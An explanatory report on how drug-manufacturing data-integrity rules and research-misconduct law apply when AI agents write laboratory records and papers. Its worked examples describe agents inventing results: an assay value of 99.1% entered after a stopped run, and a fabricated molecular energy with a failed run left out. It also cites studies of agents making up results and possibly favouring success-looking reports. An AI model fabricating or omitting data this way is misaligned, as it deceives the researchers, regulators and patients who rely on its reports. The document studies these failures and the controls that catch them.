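Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of machine-written papers. Reviewers wouldn't have time to read them by hand; the researchers in the two-paper study spent over a hundred hours on their agents' logs. Software can do some of the work, and the Agents4Science *Paper Submissions* page has a column next to the review scores for the result of an agent's audit of each paper's code.

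*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) suggests that journals also ask for a record of how each claim was checked, so that an editor can see whether it was checked by formal proof, by computation or not at all. The paper warns that a passed check applies only to the file or program checked, which may not match the author's claim.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the agent has to save its plans before it runs the experiments, in a record it can add to but not rewrite. A reviewer can then compare the plans with the paper and ask what happened to any missing experiment. If the four unreported candidates in Luo and colleagues' selection test had been recorded this way, a reviewer would at least know they existed.

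## What do data-integrity rules require when an agent writes laboratory records?

Journals seldom ask for the records behind a paper, but the law requires drug manufacturers and safety-testing laboratories to keep such records and show them to inspectors. Many use an electronic laboratory notebook, a program in which staff describe experiments, import or type in results, attach instrument files and sign finished entries. Agents can also write in some of these notebooks, including the one that Penkov and Shen redesigned for their materials laboratory.

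### Which laboratories do the rules bind?

The rules depend on what a record is for. In the United States, current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) covers drug production, including tests of ingredients and finished batches. Good laboratory practice (GLP) covers animal studies and other non-clinical safety studies that support an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets the conditions under which FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones. Part 11 applies to any electronic record that FDA regulations require, except some food records.

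Most academic research falls outside all three. A university chemist who asks an agent about butane needs no Part 11 audit trail, although a funder or the university may have its own records policy. The same chemist would have to follow GLP in a toxicity study meant for a drug application.

| Text | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US 21 CFR Part 11 | Electronic records and signatures under FDA rules | In force |
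| US 21 CFR Part 58 (GLP) | Non-clinical safety studies | In force |
| FDA guidance on data integrity (2018) | Drug-manufacturing records | Final, but not binding |
| OECD guidance on GLP data integrity (2021) | Safety studies under the OECD's GLP principles | Advisory |
| EU Annex 11 (2011) | Computerised systems in drug manufacture | In force, with a revision in draft |
| EU Annex 22 | AI in drug manufacture | Draft |

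The two annexes belong to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S, an international association of inspectorates, drafted the new texts together. PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) invited comments on them from July to October 2025. The revised Annex 11 would strengthen controls on audit trails, electronic signatures and system security.

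EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the planned publication date for Annex 22. By mid-November 2026, PIC/S had announced changes to other parts of its guide but not the adoption of either draft.

### An agent's entry against the ALCOA+ criteria

Inspectors often judge records by nine criteria, abbreviated as ALCOA+. The letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original (or a true copy) and accurate, and the plus stands for complete, consistent, enduring and available. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) links each of the first five to binding regulations.

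| Criterion | How an agent's entry could fail it |
|---|---|
| Attributable | The agent writes through an analyst's account |
| Legible | The entry gives a number without its unit |
| Contemporaneous | The agent writes up the morning's tests in the evening |
| Original | The laboratory keeps the agent's sentence but not the instrument's file |
| Accurate | The number differs from the one the instrument returned |
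| Complete | The agent leaves out a failed or repeated run |
| Consistent | The entry has an earlier time than the measurement |
| Enduring | The laboratory deletes the agent's execution log after a month |
| Available | Only the model's provider has a copy of the log |

The first criterion is the hardest for an agent to meet. The FDA guidance suggests asking whether activities are "attributable to a specific individual", and it lists the user ID of the person who ran a test among the data a laboratory might need to keep. The US rules for GLP require automated systems to identify the individual responsible for entering data at the time of entry. An agent is not a person and cannot take that responsibility, so the record needs to identify both the agent's own account and the person who answers for its work. If the agent uses the analyst's account, the record will name someone who may not have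 seen the entry.

The original record of a measurement is normally the file the instrument wrote, together with its metadata, the contextual information needed to understand it. For example, FDA notes that the number 23 is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". An agent that reads 98.9% from an instrument file and types it into the notebook has created a second record, which is accurate only if it matches the first. FDA also expects laboratories to keep the metadata required to reconstruct a regulated activity. This may include the agent's execution log, because if the agent chose how to process the measurement, the log could be the only record of what it did.

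A time stamp shows when someone made an entry, which can be hours after the measurement. An agent that tests 20 samples and then writes up the results from a summary of its context can give every entry a correct time stamp, but the entries will not be contemporaneous. The delay also gives the agent more opportunities to mix up the results.

### An assay value the instrument never returned

Suppose a manufacturer has to measure how much of the drug its tablets contain, a test called an assay. The figures are invented for illustration. The laboratory dissolves the tablets and uses liquid chromatography, which separates the substances and records each one as a peak. If the sample and a reference standard are prepared at the same nominal strength, the drug content is

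content = 100% × (peak area of the sample / peak area of the standard)

The standard has a peak area of 1,500,000. The laboratory tests tablets from the start, middle and end of the production run, and each result must be between 95.0% and 105.0% of the amount on the label.

An agent operates the instrument and fills in the notebook. The first two samples have peak areas of 1,483,500 and 1,491,000, which give results of 98.9% and 99.4%. During the third run, the pressure rises too high and the instrument stops before the drug's peak appears. The agent enters an invented result of 99.1%.

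The instrument's software and the notebook each keep an audit trail, a record of who did what and when:

| Time | System | Account | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Instrument | assay-agent | Start sample finished, area 1,483,500 |
| 14:21 | Instrument | assay-agent | Middle sample finished, area 1,491,000 |
| 14:33 | Instrument | assay-agent | End sample stopped, high pressure, no peak |
| 14:41 | Notebook | assay-agent | Result created for end sample, 99.1% |

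Every line in this table is true. In the current text of Part 11, eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires secure, computer-generated and time-stamped audit trails of the actions that "create, modify, or delete electronic records". The notebook meets that requirement because the agent created a result of 99.1% at 14:41. An audit trail is useful for exposing later changes, such as someone replacing 93.6% with 95.6%. Here nobody changed the result after it was created, so the notebook's trail looks the same as it would for a real result.

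**Second-person review.** US manufacturing rules require a second person to review laboratory records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with standards. Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance in Response to Continued Lapses* (2018) explains that FDA recommends reviewing audit trails as often as the data themselves, for example before the release of a batch. Here the reviewer has to open the instrument's audit trail, where the line at 14:33 shows that the third run produced no result. The notebook shows three plausible values within the limits, and its own audit trail does not reveal the missing result.

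The analyst signs for the results, and the reviewer signs for the review. Under Part 11, each electronic signature belongs to one individual, and the signed record must show that person's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as authorship or approval. A signature without biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user ID and a password, and only its owner may use it. An agent that signed with the analyst's password would therefore break the rules, even if the analyst had agreed. The analyst and reviewer can still approve a false number even when both sign correctly.

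**Batch decision.** The quality unit, the department that approves or rejects batches, sees three results within the limits and two valid signatures, and releases the batch. If the tablets from the end of the run contain only 93.6% of the labelled amount because the powder separated in the press, a correct result would have led the unit to reject the batch. Even if the actual content were 99.1%, the release would be unlawful, because US law treats a drug as adulterated if the controls on its manufacture do not meet CGMP.

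An accurate entry would state that the third run stopped and gave no value. The laboratory could then investigate the pressure problem and repeat the test. The failed run would stay in the batch record because FDA requires a documented scientific reason for excluding a result. Even when a result is excluded, FDA expects the full record to keep the original data.

People make false entries of this kind too. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* describes a microbiologist who recorded collecting routine samples and later admitted that nobody had collected them. FDA put all drugs from the facility on an import alert in April 2026. In a review of earlier warning letters, Alston & Bird (2018) list batch records of activities that never took place and records signed by people who had not reviewed them. An agent can fill in many more records than a microbiologist,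 so checks designed for occasional human dishonesty may miss more false entries.

### Which control would catch it?

The most reliable control would prevent the agent from typing results. Part 11 requires authority checks, which limit who can alter a record or carry out an operation. It also requires device checks, where appropriate, to establish whether data come from a valid source. A manufacturer could use both to make the notebook's assay field accept only values sent by the chromatography software, each with the identifier of a completed run. The third run never finished, so the field would stay empty. Part 11 does not prescribe this design, and a laboratory could have working audit trails and signatures and still let its agent type results.

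Direct transfer also has weaknesses. The agent might select the middle sample's result for the end sample, so the software also has to compare the sample identifiers. And if the agent can reprocess measurements, it can change a value before the transfer. The area of a peak depends on where the software draws the baseline beneath it, and according to the FDA guidance, moving the baseline can make peaks appear smaller or larger. If the third run had finished at 93.6% and the agent had redrawn the baseline to get 95.2%, the notebook would receive 95.2% as a genuine instrument result. The audit trail would help here, because FDA expects it to include the settings used to measure the peak and the details of any reprocessing. FDA also expects the laboratory to document why it reprocessed the data.

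Some instruments only display a reading, so someone has to type it in. For critical data entered by hand, the 2011 version of Annex 11 calls for an additional accuracy check by a second operator or by validated electronic means. The second operator would have to compare the entry with the instrument's printout or read the display independently, because a match with the agent's report would only show that the agent had written the same number twice.

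In a GLP study, the laboratory's quality assurance unit must also check that the results in the final report accurately reflect the raw data. The unit will catch the false value if it treats the instrument file as the raw data, but not if it uses the agent's notebook entry instead.

Testing some of the remaining tablets would be a weaker control. A new result of 93.6% would show that the batch was bad but not that the agent had invented the earlier figure. If the invented figure was close to the true content, the new test would find nothing wrong.

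The manufacturer could have found the problem before using the agent on real batches. FDA expects companies to validate each regulated workflow for its intended use, and warns that testing the computer system alone does not show that a particular workflow runs correctly. For this agent, validation would have to include stopped runs, missing peaks and incomplete files as well as normal samples, because copying good results correctly does not show what the agent does when a result is missing.

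### What have regulators decided about agents?

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, addressed the use of AI agents in drug manufacturing. Purolea, a Michigan maker of homeopathic products, had used agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records. It had not carried out process validation, which tests whether a manufacturing process works reliably. When inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

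The letter states that if the company resumes production and uses AI for CGMP work, an authorised human from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Earlier warning letters involving AI had dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' commentary *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) makes clear that FDA does not prohibit using AI to help with CGMP work.

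"Any output" is broad enough to include an assay result. But the letter is about documents rather than measurements, and it applies existing rules to one company that also had insects in its facility and released products without testing them for microbes. It does not specify what the human reviewer should compare the output with. In the assay example, a person reviewed the agent's entry and cleared it even though the value was false.

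The European draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, is stricter. It covers AI models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. It states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An assay result affects at least the last two, so under the draft the agent in the example could not enter it. For non-critical work, qualified staff would be responsible for making sure the model's output was suitable.

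The draft excludes these models because their output can vary when the input stays the same. This variation makes validation harder, since a model that passes a test once might fail it the next time. But a model with consistent output can still write false entries. For example, a language model set to always choose its most probable token could enter 99.1% for every stopped run.

Many commenters on the draft opposed banning particular technologies and preferred rules based on how critical the task is and how the company intends to use the model, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. EMA is reconsidering the exclusion. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop planned for 30 June and 1 July 2026, for which the agency asked experts how reliably guardrails (software limits and checks around a model) can prevent or detect "fabricated data". It also asked whether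 some critical decisions should stay off limits regardless of guardrails and human oversight.

What data-integrity rules require probably depends on the type of guardrail. In the account-balance test by Sethi and colleagues, even the most effective instruction did not eliminate dishonest answers. A notebook that accepts assay results only from the instrument's software would block typed values however the model behaved, and inspectors could test that restriction without predicting what the model will write.

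## Who is responsible when an agent fabricates data?

A drug manufacturer can break the law by keeping a false record even if nobody meant to deceive. Research-misconduct rules, by contrast, apply to people, and most also take into account what the person knew or how careless they were. Reporting the same invented number can therefore be misconduct for one researcher and an honest mistake for another.

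### What counts as misconduct in the United States

The main US rule for biomedical research is Part 93 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the current text in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), and institutions must apply it to allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026.

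Misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the record misrepresents the research. In the folded-molecule example, inventing the energy of 6.85 kcal/mol for shape C would count as fabrication. Changing A's energy from 7.42 to 7.24, or leaving out C's failed run, would count as falsification. The untested hydrogen-bond explanation would probably count as neither, because an explanation is not data or a result.

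A false number is not enough for a finding of misconduct. The eCFR text lists three requirements:

- The conduct departs significantly from the accepted practices of the research community.
- The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- The evidence makes the allegation more likely true than not.

The institution or HHS has to prove all three, and honest error is not misconduct. A person acts intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware of it, and recklessly if they do, review or report research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

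Recklessness matters most for agents, because a researcher who never opened the execution log cannot have known that a particular value was false. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases for HHS, explains how to apply the definition in its nonbinding *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026). A lack of care makes someone reckless only if the person knew there was a risk of fabrication in the particular circumstances. When HHS was drafting the rule, several commenters asked for examples that would distinguish careless from reckless supervision, but neither the rule nor the guidance gives any.

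### European and German rules

*The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023) is a framework for self-regulation published by ALLEA, the federation of European academies. According to the code, the European Commission treats it as the primary standard for EU-funded research. The code uses the same three categories as the US rule, but its definition of fabrication does not mention a state of mind, so national rules and institutions decide how much fault a finding of misconduct requires. It also lists hiding the use of AI in creating content as an unacceptable practice.

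Under the rules of the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, false statements are misconduct if a researcher makes them intentionally or through gross negligence. In German law, gross negligence is an especially serious failure to take care, such as ignoring something that should have been obvious to anyone. A person can be grossly negligent without thinking about the risk at all, whereas the U.S. rule, Part 93, requires that the person knew of the risk.

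### Three researchers and one invented energy

Suppose three chemists each publish the agent's energy of 6.85 kcal/mol for shape C. In each case, the log shows that the calculation failed. The table gives the likely outcomes, assuming that publishing an unchecked value departs significantly from accepted practice.

| What the chemist knew | US Part 93 | European Code | German DFG rules |
|---|---|---|---|
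| Had no idea that agents invent values, and did not check | Probably honest error | Depends on national or institutional rules | Misconduct only if failing to check was grossly negligent |
| Knew that this agent had invented values before, and did not check | Probably reckless | Probably fabrication | At least gross negligence, probably |
| Read the error message and published anyway | Knowing, and perhaps intentional | Fabrication | Intentional |

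The National Science Foundation (NSF), another US funder, has a policy that covers misconduct "directly or through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", including AI tools, as quoted in Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*. Under this policy, the chemist who knew the risk could not avoid responsibility by objecting that the agent made up the number and the chemist only reported it. Part 93 has no such phrase, but its definition of recklessness covers reporting results despite a known risk of fabrication, which seems to include fabrication by someone or something else.

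The case of the chemist who read the error message is the simplest in law but can be hard to prove. A log may have thousands of lines, so showing that the chemist opened it does not prove that they read the line about C. An investigation committee could compare drafts of the paper. If one draft reported the failed run and a later one gave 6.85, that would be strong evidence that the chemist knew the run had failed.

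Agents also make one of the usual signs of intent less reliable. When a person's falsifications all support the same hypothesis, the Office of Research Integrity counts this as evidence that the person acted intentionally and knowingly. But if training has rewarded an agent for reports that look successful, its errors could all favour the hypothesis without the researcher knowing.

### Do published failure rates make unchecked use reckless?

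The argument that they do begins with the many warnings that now exist. In a July 2025 notice, quoted in the University of Maine's *NIH Notice*, the NIH told grant applicants that using AI may result in "plagiarism, fabricated citations, or other kinds of research misconduct". In the tests described earlier, 114 of 135 machine-written papers failed an integrity check, and about one in six research runs contained made-up results.

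The best models in the second of those tests made up results in 3% of runs. If a paper relied on 20 such runs and the failures were independent, the chance that at least one contained a made-up result would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A researcher who knew this and still published without reading any of the logs would find it hard to deny being indifferent to the risk.

The counter-argument is that a published rate does not establish what a particular researcher knew. The chemist may never have read the studies, and under the ORI guidance it isn't enough that the chemist should have taken more care. The rates also vary widely between models and were measured on other tasks and harnesses. Human colleagues make mistakes too. About half of the psychology papers in the check mentioned earlier had at least one inconsistent p-value, but few people would call it reckless to trust a co-author's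 statistics.

The counter-argument is right about published rates on their own. It is much weaker if the agent had already invented a value in the same laboratory, or if the harness had flagged the answer as doubtful, because the researcher then knew of a risk in those circumstances. Partial checking counts in the researcher's favour. Someone who compared every main result with the log but missed an error in an appendix was probably careless rather than indifferent.

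It is harder to decide whether publishing unchecked values departs from accepted practice. Part 93 defines accepted practices by funders' requirements and by commonly accepted professional codes or norms. A respondent could argue that publishing unchecked values was normal because most chemists in the field did it, but under this definition a common habit is not automatically an accepted practice. NIH (2026) warns that reckless use of AI tools in ways that deviate from accepted practice may be misconduct. In August 2026 ORI published guidance on generative AI in misconduct cases. According to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, a summary by the consultancy Ankura, the guidance leaves institutions to judge norms that are still changing.

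If researchers are responsible only for risks they knew about, a researcher who avoids learning about agents' failures is harder to hold responsible than one who took a training course. *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* argues that intent is difficult to establish afterwards, and that research communities should set binding standards for AI use in advance. A standard might, for example, require authors to compare each main result with the log and keep the log for several years. A committee could check whether they had done so without establishing their intent. However, a detailed standard could soon be out of date.

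### Why an agent cannot be an author

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors both hold that an AI tool cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The medical editors' committee also requires every author to agree to be accountable for the work. The Agents4Science conference made AI systems primary authors as a deliberate exception.

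Naming an agent as an author would not protect the people involved. HHS (2025) defines the respondent in a misconduct case as an individual, so neither software nor the company that sells it can face a case under Part 93, regardless of whether a model can intend to deceive.

A chemist who didn't know that an agent had fabricated data may have committed no misconduct, but is still accountable for the paper and has to correct it. Disclosing the agent's role doesn't remove that duty, and Ankura notes that under the ORI guidance, disclosure doesn't rule out a misconduct finding either. Disclosure can still help in a defence, and hiding or misdescribing the use of AI to generate data may itself raise concerns about fabrication or falsification.

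### The author, the institution or the developer?

The best argument for holding the author alone responsible is that the author decides whether to publish and is usually the last person who could compare the report with the log. If responsibility were divided, each party could assume that another had checked. This position also matches the authorship rules and NSF's policy on tools. It is least fair when the author could not have checked, for example because the provider ran the tool on its own servers and kept no usable record.

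One position is that the university shares responsibility, because it chooses which agents to license, how long to keep their logs and whether staff have time to check them. Storing every log would help all of its laboratories, whereas a student may be unable to change the setup. Part 93 partly supports this position. Under it, HHS and institutions "share responsibility for the integrity of the research process", and institutions must foster an environment that discourages misconduct.

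These duties do not require a policy on agents. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI's Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence Released* states that institutions need not cover generative AI in their misconduct procedures, though a policy may help committees decide cases. UK institutions are already writing policies, and *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (Uttley, 2026) analysed published documents from 44 higher education institutions and 23 research organisations.

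Developers share responsibility because they control some of the causes of false reports. In the account-balance test, a required status line in the prompt almost eliminated dishonest answers, yet none of the agent frameworks examined had instructions for failed tools. Developers can also see failures across thousands of users, while each laboratory sees only its own. The Aalto Data Agents university course *Research Integrity, Authorship & Policies* teaches that developers and researchers have separate responsibilities for AI.

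The main objection to holding developers responsible is that they cannot know how a chemist will use a number or whether anyone will check it. Misconduct rules are also a poor way to hold a company responsible, since Part 93 allows cases only against individuals. Purchase contracts could do more, for instance by requiring complete logs and explicit error messages.

The case for holding the author responsible is strongest on the question of who must answer for a published paper. This does not mean that only the author should have to prevent errors. The evidence on harnesses suggests that developers could prevent many errors with less effort than authors would need to find them.

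### Are there confirmed cases?

No public misconduct finding from 2025 or 2026 appears to rest on data that an agent invented without being asked. Several documented events are similar. FabScore labelled claims as fabricated in most of the Agents4Science papers it examined, but those research labels are not findings against a person. The FDA's letter to Purolea was about documents that agents had written rather than invented measurements.

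Made-up references are much better documented than data fabricated by agents. But Ankura explains that, under the ORI guidance, a made-up reference may not count as fabrication unless the references are themselves the data, as they can be in a literature review.

People who ask a chatbot to invent a dataset and then publish it as real have fabricated data in the ordinary sense, and the model did what they asked. A retraction notice that mentions only "AI-generated data" would not distinguish this from a case in which an agent fabricated data without being asked.

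The lack of findings is weak evidence that such cases are rare. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Continues to Advance Research Integrity Through Oversight, Education, and Partnership* reports 446 allegations in 2025. *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (The Scientist, 2025) reports that the office had published only two findings with two weeks left in the year, compared with about ten in a typical year. The article links the drop to questions about staff cuts and leadership changes. Cases also take time, and the office oversees only research connected with Public Health Service funding.

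### What happens after a false value is published?

Journals normally correct a paper if the error affects a small part of otherwise reliable work, and retract it if the findings are unreliable. COPE's guidelines allow retraction for honest error as well as for misconduct. A correction may be enough if the energy of shape C is one line in a long table, but if the paper's main conclusion depends on that value, the journal should retract the paper, whether or not the chemist knew the value was wrong.

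The journal does not have to wait for a misconduct finding. Part 93 allows 90 days for an initial inquiry and 180 for an investigation, and either can take longer. The confidentiality rules let institutions warn editors about unreliable data in the meantime.

The institution also has to secure the evidence, which can be difficult with agents because, as Ankura points out, the relevant material may be in chat histories, personal devices or a provider's systems. Under Part 93, destroying records counts as evidence of misconduct if the researcher did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegation. If a provider deleted a log on schedule before anyone complained, the deletion would not count against the researcher in this way, but the log might have been the best proof of an honest error.

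If the unaware chemist learns after publication that 6.85 is false and uses it again in a grant application, the chemist is then knowingly using a false value.

By then, other researchers may have used the value. Suppose a meta-analysis takes a weighted average of the effects from three trials. Two real trials have effects of 0.10 and 0.15 and weights of 40 each. A third has a weight of 20 and an effect of 0.60 that an agent invented. Each weight is the inverse of the trial's variance, so the standard error of the combined effect is one divided by the square root of the total weight.

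| | Combined effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With the invented effect | 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.42 |
| Without it | 0.125 | −0.09 to 0.34 |

The treatment appears to work when the invented effect is included, but the remaining data are compatible with no effect. Retracting the third trial does not change the published meta-analysis, so its authors have to notice the retraction and repeat the calculation. Other errors have already spread through citations, including the wrong preprint identifier that reached hundreds of later papers.

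False values can also reach later language models. A model trained on a paper that contains one may learn the value without the paper's retraction notice, which is often a separate document and may appear after training. An agent that searches the literature may find a preprint copy with no notice attached. Nobody appears to have measured how often agents' invented values spread in these ways. A harness could reduce the risk by checking each source for a retraction notice before passing the source's numbers to the model.
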